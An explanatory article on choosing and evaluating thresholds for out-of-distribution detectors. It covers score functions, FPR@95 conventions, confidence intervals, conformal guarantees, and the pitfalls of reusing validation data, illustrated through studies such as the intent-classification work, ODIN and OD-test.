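# Choosing the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector and testing it on held-out data

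## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because most models cannot decline to answer. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the image shows nothing on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies from its users and, without some additional mechanism, labels each one as a dish.

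An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score, which is higher the more the input differs from the training data. When the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the surrounding system can refuse the input, pass it to a person or switch to a more cautious mode. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and out-of-distribution inputs, on which the detector should raise an alarm, are called outliers.

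Most research in the field is about improving scores. Anyone who installs a detector also has to choose a threshold and measure how often the detector errs at that threshold, and both steps require the right data.

### From a score to an alarm

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed one of the simplest scores. A neural classifier computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability. This maximum softmax probability tends to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score that tends to be higher for unusual ones.

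Suppose a classifier labels photographs as cats, dogs or horses, and the detector's score is one minus the largest class probability. For one photograph, the classifier computes the numbers 4, 1 and 0, which become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the score is 0.06. For another, it computes 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so the largest probability is only 0.41 and the score is 0.59. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector accepts the first photograph and raises an alarm on the second.

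A classifier's probabilities are useful for ranking inputs, but the tester has to learn from data where to set the threshold. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%. Rejecting everything below 50% confidence would have let most of the noise through. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually received an even higher probability.

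### What counts as an outlier

A detector can compute scores without a definition of an outlier, but testers need one to collect outliers for the test. The clearest case is semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier cannot label the frog correctly because it has no label for frogs.

The input conditions can also change while the classes stay the same, for example because of rain, blur, poor light or a different camera. This is usually called covariate shift, and there is less agreement on what a detector should do about it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, because they think a classifier should still recognise the dog. Other researchers have built outlier sets from such photographs.

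Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how hard it is to decide which images count as outliers. They brightened test photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the mildest setting to 80%, 55% and 38%. It is unclear whether the images at 80% accuracy are outliers. The classifier still labels most of them correctly, so flagging them all would discard many correct predictions.

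They propose dropping the question and defining the target as any input that the model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope. This definition is precise, and a tester with labelled data can apply it directly. However, it also covers ordinary inputs that the model misclassifies, which a detector of unusual inputs may not be designed to flag. The target also depends on the particular model, so retraining the classifier changes which inputs are out of scope. Hendrycks and Gimpel had treated detecting errors and detecting outliers as two separate problems.

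Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also distinguish inputs unlike the training data from inputs on which the model fails, and add a third category for inputs outside the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. Their application is a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An image may be unlike the training images, the model may fail to find the runway in it, or the weather may be outside the specification, and all three can be true of the same image.

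Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on how the test defines an anomaly. An alarm on a dark but correctly classified photograph is a success if the detector is meant to find dark images, but a false alarm if it is meant to find misclassified ones. Evaluators therefore have to choose the definition before the test data.

### Four sets of data

A sound test needs data in four roles.

- The training set serves to fit the model and, for many scores, the scoring method too. It is a poor guide to the threshold, because the model has already adapted to these particular inputs and may give them lower scores than it gives new ones.
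- The validation set consists of data kept out of training, and its purpose is to fix the threshold. In the simplest case it is entirely in-distribution. Some testers add a few outliers in order to compare settings of the detector.
- The in-distribution test set serves to measure how often the detector raises an alarm without cause, once the threshold is final.
- The outlier test sets serve to measure how often the detector stays silent when it should not. Each kind of anomaly, or scenario, has a set of its own.

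The CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues follows this plan. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. The classifier trains on 50,000 of them. Of the 10,000 official test images, 1,000 form the validation set and 9,000 remain for testing. The test outliers come from other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark also includes 1,000 validation outliers for tuning, from 20 categories that do not appear among the test outliers.

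If a tester tries twenty detector settings on the test outliers and reports the best result, that result partly reflects how well the chosen setting happened to suit those images. Zhang and colleagues name several earlier papers that tuned on test data and warn that this gives overoptimistic results. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) apply the same reasoning to the threshold in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They allow testers to choose it using in-distribution data or a separate set of validation outliers, but never the outliers in the final evaluation, because nobody knows in advance which outliers a system will meet.

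### Measuring the errors

At a given threshold, a detector can make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs on which it raises an alarm. The miss rate is the share of outliers on which it raises no alarm, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold never increases the false alarm rate and never decreases the miss rate. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every outlier. Neither rate depends on how common outliers are in use, but that base rate does affect the share of alarms that are genuine.

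Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting as half. For example, if three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.9, the outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A score unrelated to whether an input is an outlier gives 50%. An AUROC of 100% means that some threshold separates the two groups of test inputs without error.

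The AUROC does not account for the choice of threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors with the same AUROC, 84.68%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, the detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 46% to 63%. Even an AUROC of 100% doesn't show whether the range of thresholds that achieve perfect separation is wide or extremely narrow, and in practice the person setting the threshold has no test outliers to help find that range.

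### FPR@95 and its two meanings

Most papers use FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, to report performance at a specific threshold. The name has two meanings because researchers disagree on which class is "positive".

Under one convention, in-distribution inputs are the positive class. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts. FPR@95 is then the fraction of outliers that the detector misses. *In or Out?* (2023) clearly defines it this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention.

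Under the opposite convention, outliers are the positive class. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the outliers, and FPR@95 is the resulting false alarm rate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) define it this way in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error.

Even successive versions of one benchmark differ in which class they treat as positive. The original *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses in-distribution data, while version 1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) uses outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the conventions. It names outliers as the positive class but describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of in-distribution data correctly. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector,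 because the false positives would be the remaining in-distribution inputs. The intended quantity is presumably the miss rate.

The difference is large enough to change a comparison. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) calculated both figures for the same detectors in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*. They used CIFAR-10 and SHIPS, their own collection of images of vessels, buoys and people on the water, and averaged the results over several outlier sets. One of the networks was trained with artificial outliers, which the training procedure generates near the edge of the known classes.

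| In-distribution data | Detector | Miss rate at 95% acceptance | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 51.70% | 30.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | With artificial outliers | 23.96% | 27.71% |
| SHIPS | Plain network | 54.66% | 48.62% |
| SHIPS | With artificial outliers | 32.26% | 44.17% |

On CIFAR-10, artificial outliers cut the miss rate by more than half but the false alarm rate at 95% detection by only a tenth. The figures 51.70% and 30.84% both describe the same network, but a reader who found them in separate papers could easily conclude that the paper reporting 30.84% had the better detector.

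The two conventions also require different data. A tester needs only in-distribution data to find the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, but needs outliers to find the one that catches 95% of outliers, which changes whenever the outliers do. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

### A worked example

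A tester has 1,000 in-distribution validation inputs and wants a false alarm rate of about 5%. The tester sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the 950th lowest, which leaves 50 inputs above it. The tester still has to measure the false alarm rate on the in-distribution test set, because the threshold was chosen to produce 5% on the validation inputs.

Next the tester runs 200 outliers from one scenario through the detector. The detector raises an alarm on 170 and misses 30, so the observed miss rate is 15%. This is an estimate of the true rate, and another 200 outliers from the same scenario would probably give a slightly different figure.

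The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that could plausibly produce 30 misses in 200 independent trials. Its lower end is the rate at which 30 or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 30 or fewer would. For this test the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 21%, so the test can't distinguish a detector that misses about one outlier in ten from one that misses one in five. With 300 misses in 2,000 outliers, which is the same observed rate, the interval shrinks to about 13.5% to 16.6%.

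Small test sets are most misleading when the detector misses nothing. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in N independent trials is (1 − p) to the power N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the detector had caught all 200 outliers, the bound would still be about 1.5%. To bring it below 1%, the tester needs about 300 outliers with no misses, and to bring it below 0.1%, about 3,000.

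These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Two hundred consecutive frames from one video of one deer are much closer to a single trial than to 200. The interval from 10% to 21% also covers chance variation only within the kind of outlier tested, so it is not an estimate for outliers in general.

### What in-distribution data can settle

The false alarm rate depends only on in-distribution inputs, so in-distribution data are enough to control it. This assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition, as Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. For example, cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable even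 though each card changes the odds for the next. Validation images from summer and new images from winter are generally not exchangeable, because the season distinguishes the two sets.

If a new in-distribution input is exchangeable with the 1,000 validation inputs and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It lies above the 950th validation score in 51 of those places, so the probability of a false alarm is 51/1,001, or about 5.1%. Raising the threshold slightly to correct for the finite sample brings this just under 5%. The probability is an average over possible validation sets as well as new inputs, so the false-alarm rate for a single validation set can be higher or lower. The argument does not depend on how the score works or on outliers.

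The same reasoning reveals a weakness in the common rule of setting the threshold at the highest validation score. With N validation scores, a new normal input exceeds the maximum with probability 1/(N + 1), so the false alarm rate is determined by the amount of validation data and not chosen by the tester. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines the rule in intrusion detection, where a detector looks for attacks in records of a computer's activity. For one detector, using only part of the validation day's data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with no change to the detector or its test scores.

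No comparable argument exists for the miss rate. New in-distribution inputs are exchangeable with the validation set, but outliers by definition are not, and their scores may lie anywhere. At a fixed threshold, the detector may catch every outlier of one kind and miss every outlier of another.

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uncertain predictions on photographs of house numbers. At 95% acceptance, the detector then caught 99.8% of house numbers, compared with 13.7% before this training. It caught only 9.9% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs not used in training, which was slightly fewer than before. A house-number classifier trained in the same way, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, caught practically all outliers, including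 three kinds that were new to it. A tester who saw only the results on the training outliers could not have told the two networks apart.

Miss rates also vary across outlier sets when a detector is not trained on real outliers. The best CIFAR-10 detector of Becktor and colleagues, again at 95% acceptance, missed 0.13% of outliers in one set of scene photographs and 32.39% in another. Its average miss rate over six outlier sets was about 12%, but would have been below 4% without the two hardest sets, textures and the Places365 scenes.

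## Setting the threshold on data the classifier has already used: an intent classification study

Developers can use a validation set to control false alarms only if its inputs are exchangeable with new ones. They often undermine this condition without noticing, because before setting the threshold they use the same set to decide how to train the classifier, picking the version that does best on those inputs.

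In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) measured the consequences in intent classification. An intent classifier assigns a user's request to one of a list of known purposes, such as reporting a lost bank card, so that a dialogue system can respond. Requests with any other purpose are outliers, which the system should reject.

### Seven datasets and four scores

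The study uses seven datasets of short texts. CLINC has 150 intents, BANK has 77 kinds of customer-service query, and StackOverflow has 20 classes of technical question. The other four are ROSTD, BANK77OOS, OOSBANK and OOSCREDIT. All the datasets except BANK and StackOverflow come with outliers. For those two, Khosla and Gangadharaiah treated three quarters of the classes as known and the rest as unknown. The validation sets contain between 500 and 4,000 known requests.

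Every detector starts from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which the two researchers trained further to classify the known intents. Two of the scores, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, use the classifier's outputs. The energy score combines all the numbers that the classifier computes before the softmax. The other two scores use distances, treating each request as a point in space, given by the long list of numbers with which RoBERTa represents it. For the Mahalanobis score, the tester fits a normal distribution to each intent's points and measures how far a new request lies from the nearest intent's centre, allowing for how widely the points spread in each direction. For the cosine score, the tester finds the validation request most similar to the new one, and the score rises as that similarity falls.

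Khosla and Gangadharaiah chose the threshold that maximised the sum of the accuracy on known validation requests and the share of validation outliers caught, which requires some outliers in the validation data. *DROID* (2025), a more recent intent detector, uses only known requests to set its threshold. Both thresholds depend on the scores of the known validation requests.

The first round of experiments used the same known requests to tune the classifier and to set the threshold. The distance scores had the best test AUROC on all seven datasets, but most of their thresholds failed. On BANK, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 86.7% for the maximum softmax probability. But its test accuracy, the share of requests that the system classified or rejected correctly, was 44.3%, down from 96.6% on the validation set. The maximum softmax probability had a test accuracy of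 82.2%.

The cosine score reached 52.5% accuracy on BANK77OOS. Rejecting every request would have given 51%, because 2,080 of the 4,080 test requests are outliers. The system rejected nearly every request, including those it had been trained to handle.

### Why the threshold comes out too low

Training moves each training request's point closer to those of other requests with the same intent, which lowers its score. Tuning also lowers the scores of the validation requests, though less, because the version of the classifier that does best on them does so partly by chance. Both groups therefore tend to score lower than new requests from the same users. If a tester sets the threshold so that 5% of these scores lie above it, more than 5% of new requests with known intents will exceed it.

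The following scores are invented. The tester wants a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Requests | Scores | Above 4 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, used in tuning | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Known, new | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Outliers | 7, 9, 10, 12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A threshold of 4 appears to meet the target on requests the classifier has already used, but it produces a 40% false alarm rate on new ones. A threshold of 6 would have met the target and still caught every outlier. The test AUROC is 97.5% regardless of the threshold, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

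Khosla and Gangadharaiah found this pattern when they plotted the Mahalanobis distances for CLINC. None of the known validation requests had a distance above about 3,000, but a substantial number of the known test requests did. The outliers had similar distances in both sets.

They suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation requests. Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because the maximum softmax probability came from a classifier with the same tuning, and its threshold worked almost as well in testing as in validation. On BANK, its accuracy was 83.1% in validation and 82.2% in testing.

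The cosine score has a more specific problem if the tester scores each validation request against the whole validation set. The request's closest match is then itself, so it receives the lowest possible score, whereas a new request has no such perfect match. The published results are consistent with this, since the cosine score's validation AUROC was 100.0% on all seven datasets.

Something similar may have happened with the Mahalanobis score. Khosla and Gangadharaiah do not state which data they used to fit the normal distributions, but they follow the method in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021), which uses the validation set. A centre computed from a few dozen requests lies closer, on average, to those requests than to new ones.

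### Holding out part of the validation set

The fix was to split the known validation requests at random, keeping two thirds for tuning the classifier and using the other third, together with the validation outliers, only to set the threshold. The table shows test accuracy in per cent before and after this change, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
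|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 90.1 → 90.9 | 83.7 → 92.1 | 52.3 → 91.8 |
| ROSTD | 87.0 → 87.1 | 94.2 → 96.9 | 69.3 → 96.8 |
| BANK77OOS | 79.7 → 79.5 | 71.6 → 83.4 | 52.5 → 83.1 |
| OOSBANK | 86.8 → 88.2 | 75.4 → 91.0 | 77.7 → 90.7 |
| OOSCREDIT | 86.4 → 88.7 | 85.6 → 93.7 | 81.3 → 93.2 |
| BANK | 82.2 → 81.6 | 44.3 → 83.7 | 36.3 → 83.6 |
| StackOverflow | 83.1 → 83.4 | 71.8 → 84.9 | 39.9 → 84.9 |

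Khosla and Gangadharaiah describe relative gains of up to 100%, but the cosine score's accuracy rose by 130% on BANK and by 113% on StackOverflow. The maximum softmax probability was more accurate than the Mahalanobis score on six of the seven datasets with the reused data, but the Mahalanobis score was more accurate on all seven with the held-out third.

The classifier performed about as well as before. It still trained on the same requests, and only the tuning set shrank. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, F1 on known intents, which combines precision and recall, changed by between −0.8 and +1.5 points. The Mahalanobis score's test AUROC changed by at most 0.3 points.

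The held-out third appears to have avoided both tuning and scoring requests against themselves, so the improvement does not show how much each contributed to the original failure. For the Mahalanobis score, reuse lowered F1 on known intents by 6 to 9 points in the two datasets with the most validation requests (3,000 and 4,000), and by 30 to 69 points in the three with 1,000 or fewer. This pattern hints at overfitting, which is usually worse with less data. The cosine score did badly even on ROSTD, which has the largest validation set, as one would expect if each request matches itself however many others there are.

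### A case where reuse changed little

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) reused even the training set in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, apparently without harm. Their detector examines every layer of an image classifier and gives a p-value, roughly the share of in-distribution reference images that look at least as unusual as the new one. Flagging images with a p-value of 5% or less amounts to setting a threshold near the 95th percentile of the reference scores.

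The detector needs reference images at three stages: for the individual channels of each layer, for the layers, and for the final score. In the valid version, the first two stages use training images and only the last uses validation images. The final comparison is still fair because any distortion from the earlier stages affects the validation images and new in-distribution images alike.

Haroush and colleagues used training images at all three stages to make their results comparable with earlier work on the same benchmark. They state that this breaks the guarantee on false alarms, and they repeated the experiment with held-out images at the last stage. The detection rates of the two versions differed by at most 0.3 points across two networks, two in-distribution datasets and three outlier sets for each.

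This agreement is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems. Following the benchmark's rules, they set the threshold for each version on the in-distribution test images, at a false alarm rate of 5%. This removed any excess false alarms caused by the reused data before the comparison began. In the intent study, too, the AUROC barely changed, but accuracy at the chosen threshold fell sharply.

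Their plots of p-values are more relevant. If the reference data are sound, at most 5% of new in-distribution images should have a p-value of 5% or less, at most 10% should have one of 10% or less, and so on. With training images as the reference, this held for every network except ResNet-34. Its p-values were too low in the middle of the range, though not at the extremes, where a detector would raise an alarm. However, these plots show the largest p-value over all classes, which makes alarms rarer and could hide some of the bias. With held-out images, the p-values followed the expected distribution.

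### When reuse does harm

Reusing validation data to set the threshold does more harm the more closely the earlier use could fit the classifier or the score to those inputs. Choosing when to stop training is a mild case. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, trained networks to recognise cats in CIFAR-10, with the other nine classes as outliers. They trained for up to 50 passes through the data, kept the network from the pass with the lowest error on the validation images, and set the threshold on the same images. For a target of 10%, the false alarm rates were 9.7%, 10.0% and 10.0% with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images in total.

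Setting aside a separate set for the threshold reduced the training data from three quarters of the images to half. The detection rate fell from 29.5% to 23.4% with 500 images and from 45.0% to 40.4% with 2,000. Liang and colleagues therefore devised a way to reuse the validation images without breaking exchangeability. For each new input, their method selects the network with the lowest total error on the validation images and the new input together, so the new input has the same influence on the choice as any validation image. Detection rates were practically the same as with simple reuse.

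Adjusting many parameters on the validation set is riskier. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, studied classifiers that output a set of labels meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The threshold for including a label comes from validation scores, much like a detector's threshold, and leaving out the correct label corresponds to a false alarm. They measured how much tuning the classifier and setting the threshold on the same data increased the gap between the actual probability and the chosen one.

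| What they tuned | CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | ImageNet, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Two parameters per class | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| The final layer | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, so the second and third rows involve far more parameters on ImageNet. The larger validation set did not make up for the extra parameters.

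Zeng and colleagues prove that if the tester only chooses among M fixed settings, using n independent validation inputs, the extra error is at most √(ln(2M)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n·ln(2M)). The same reasoning applies to a detector's false alarm rate. For 20 settings and 1,000 inputs the bound is 5.5 percentage points, so a detector set for a 5% false alarm rate could in the worst case have a rate above 10%. With 10,000 inputs the bound falls to 1.7 points. Zeng and colleagues note that the bound is not tight, and the results of Liang and colleagues suggest that the actual extra error can be much smaller.

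No such bound applies when the tester scores a validation input against a collection that contains it, as with the cosine score, because a new input is not in the collection. The simplest correction is to leave each input out of the collection when scoring it. Cross-validation extends this to the whole detector. The tester divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the detector ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and scores each part with the detector fitted without it. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) develops several methods of this kind, which also make the threshold less dependent on a single split of the data.

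These methods are most useful when data are scarce. With a separate validation set of N inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a tester with fewer than 19 inputs cannot raise alarms at the 5% level. However, these methods need more computation and give a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a separate set as the clearest way to get a guarantee that holds for small samples. Its software can also set a threshold for a detector that is already in use, provided that the tester supplies in-distribution data kept out of the detector's training.

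## Testing on outliers the detector was not tuned on: ODIN and OD-test

Many scores have their own settings, which developers often choose by trying several values on a sample of outliers. The settings may then suit that sample better than other outliers, much as Khosla and Gangadharaiah's thresholds suited only the requests they had already used. New outliers of the same kind will not reveal the problem, because they share the features that the settings have adapted to. Developers therefore need to test the detector on a kind of outlier they did not use for tuning.

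### ODIN's two parameters

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an early detector with such settings. ODIN builds on the maximum softmax probability and adds two parameters.

The first is the temperature T, by which ODIN divides all the classifier's numbers before applying the softmax function. In the earlier example, the classifier computed 4, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 for the other. At a temperature of 1,000, the largest probability falls from 0.94 to 0.3341 for the first photograph and from 0.41 to 0.3334 for the second. The tiny difference between the new scores does no harm, because only their order matters. But the temperature can also change the order of scores, because at a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest number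 and the others, which is 3.5 for the first photograph and 0.35 for the second.

The second parameter, ε, is the small amount by which ODIN shifts every pixel value before scoring the image. Each value moves up or down, whichever raises the largest probability. This tends to raise the probability more for in-distribution images than for outliers, which moves the scores of the two groups further apart.

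Liang and colleagues tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR@95 on those images, and then measured FPR@95 on the rest of the dataset. With a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, FPR@95 on patches cut from Tiny ImageNet photographs fell from 34.7% with the plain maximum softmax probability to 4.3% with ODIN.

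Each of these main results used settings tuned on the same kind of outlier as the test. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by tuning on 1,000 images from one dataset and testing on the others. Four of their seven outlier datasets were cropped (small patches) and resized (whole images, shrunk) versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes. The other three were iSUN, also scenes, and two kinds of random noise. The table gives the DenseNet's miss rates, in per cent, on the five photographic sets.

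| Test outliers | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

They concluded that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". That is fair when comparing detectors, since ODIN missed far fewer outliers than the plain score whichever set they tuned it on. But the choice did affect the miss rate, which roughly doubled on three of the datasets when they tuned on cropped LSUN instead of another set. A developer who tuned and tested on cropped LSUN would have reported a miss rate of 8.1%, while the same detector would have missed 14.9% of the resized Tiny ImageNet images.

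The difference comes from ε alone, because the best temperature was 1,000 for all seven datasets. The best ε was 0 for cropped LSUN and 0.0014 for the other six. When the in-distribution data were CIFAR-100, cropped LSUN had the largest best ε, 0.0038, so a developer could hardly have guessed the right value from how the images look. The tuning set had a proportionally smaller effect with a second classifier, a Wide ResNet. For example, misses on resized LSUN ranged from 17.6% to 25.6%.

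Liang and colleagues varied the size of the tuning set from 200 to 2,000 images and found that the miss rate settled once the set had about 1,000, so more images from the same dataset would not have helped much.

### How OD-test works

ODIN has only two parameters to adapt to the tuning outliers, and six of the seven datasets happened to give the same values for both. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tested a wider range of detectors, including some that can adapt much more. They proposed a procedure, OD-test, in which the test outliers always come from a dataset that was not used to train or tune the detector. It uses three datasets at a time: one for the in-distribution data (the source), one for the validation outliers and one for the target outliers.

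1. The tester trains the underlying model, such as an image classifier, on the training part of the source.
2. The tester picks another dataset as the validation outliers.
3. The detector's remaining settings, including the threshold, now have to separate the validation part of the source from the validation outliers as accurately as possible.
4. With everything fixed, the tester picks a third dataset as the target outliers and measures accuracy on these and the test part of the source.
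5. The tester repeats step 4 with every other permitted target, then returns to step 2 and picks new validation outliers.
6. The result is the mean of all the accuracies.

The older practice, which Shafaei and colleagues call two-dataset evaluation, differs only at step 4, where the outliers are new images from the same dataset as the validation outliers.

Suppose the source is MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the validation outliers are clothing images from FashionMNIST, and the target outliers are CIFAR-10 photographs. The tester trains a digit classifier on 50,000 MNIST images and uses one minus the maximum softmax probability as the score, so only the threshold remains to be set. The tester runs the 10,000 validation digits and the clothing images through the classifier and picks the threshold with the lowest average error rate across the two groups. Say this threshold is 0.1,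 and that it flags 4% of the digits and 94% of the clothing (these rates are invented). The accuracy is the average of 96% and 94%, or 95%.

The tester then keeps the threshold at 0.1 and runs the detector on the 10,000 test digits and the photographs. The detector again flags about 4% of the digits, because the new digits are exchangeable with the validation digits. But it flags only 70% of the photographs, so the accuracy is 83%. Two-dataset evaluation would have given about 95%. The difference is due entirely to missed outliers, since changing the target dataset doesn't affect false alarms.

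### Results with a third dataset

*OD test*, by Shafaei, Little and Schmidt, used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, according to its published code. Six of the collections served as sources: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL10, which has the largest images, at 96 by 96 pixels. NotMNIST and the noise appeared only as outliers.

The study has 46 pairs of source and outlier datasets, two fewer than the 48 possible with six sources and eight outlier sets for each. The missing two are probably CIFAR-10 with STL10 in either order, because these datasets share nine of their ten classes. Adding a third dataset turns the 46 pairs into 308 triplets. Testing 34 detector variants on each triplet took 10,472 runs.

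Accuracy fell most for the most direct method, a neural network trained to tell in-distribution images from the validation outliers. It was almost perfect in two-dataset evaluation, but on a third dataset its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. If the network still accepted nearly all in-distribution images, as its earlier results suggest, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

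Detectors that rely on a classifier's outputs lost less accuracy, but they were not accurate either. On the larger and more varied images, the methods' average accuracies lay between 60% and 78%, and ODIN did best. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images worked as well as any other method on small, simple images such as digits, but was close to guessing on the larger ones. Most methods were also much less accurate with CIFAR-100 as the source than with CIFAR-10, even though the two datasets have equally many images of the same size. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

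ResNet networks classified images more accurately than the older VGG networks, but scores based on VGG detected outliers better. These results are for detectors from 2018, and newer ones may do better. The comparison between two and three datasets is less likely to be out of date, because it depends on what the tuning could adapt to.

### Why the more flexible methods lost most

Shafaei and colleagues observed that two-dataset evaluation most overrated the methods with the most freedom in fitting their rule. They relate this to the bias-variance trade-off. A flexible rule follows its sample closely, including features that other data lack. A simple rule changes little from one sample to the next, though it may fit any data imperfectly.

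A threshold on the maximum softmax probability is a single number, and changing it does not change the order in which the classifier ranks the images. A network trained to separate two datasets has millions of adjustable weights and can use any difference between the datasets, including differences that do not distinguish other outliers. To tell digits from clothing, for example, it might learn that clothing fills more of the picture with light pixels. That rule would reject all further clothing but accept letters drawn in thin strokes.

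A detector with few parameters can still perform poorly. One method in the study put a threshold on the probability that a model of images assigned to each picture, and in some settings it did worse than guessing.

OD-test also uses the validation outliers to set the threshold, which ODIN's experiment did not. If these outliers are easy, such as random noise, a wide range of thresholds separates them perfectly from the source. The tester may choose one near the top of the range, and harder outliers will score below it. Some of the accuracy lost on the third dataset may therefore come from badly placed thresholds rather than poor scores. A tester can avoid this part of the loss by setting the threshold on in-distribution data at a chosen false alarm rate and using outliers only for the other settings.

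### How much the averages can carry

The accuracy in OD-test gives in-distribution images and outliers equal weight, as though half of all inputs were outliers. Shafaei and colleagues leave it to the user of the detector to account for the real proportion and for how serious each kind of error is. Either factor can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose one detector has false alarm and miss rates of 20%, and another has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 39%. Both have an accuracy of 80% by this measure. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, then among 10,000 inputs the first detector catches 80 of the 100 outliers and raises 1,980 false alarms. The second catches 61 and raises 99 false alarms.

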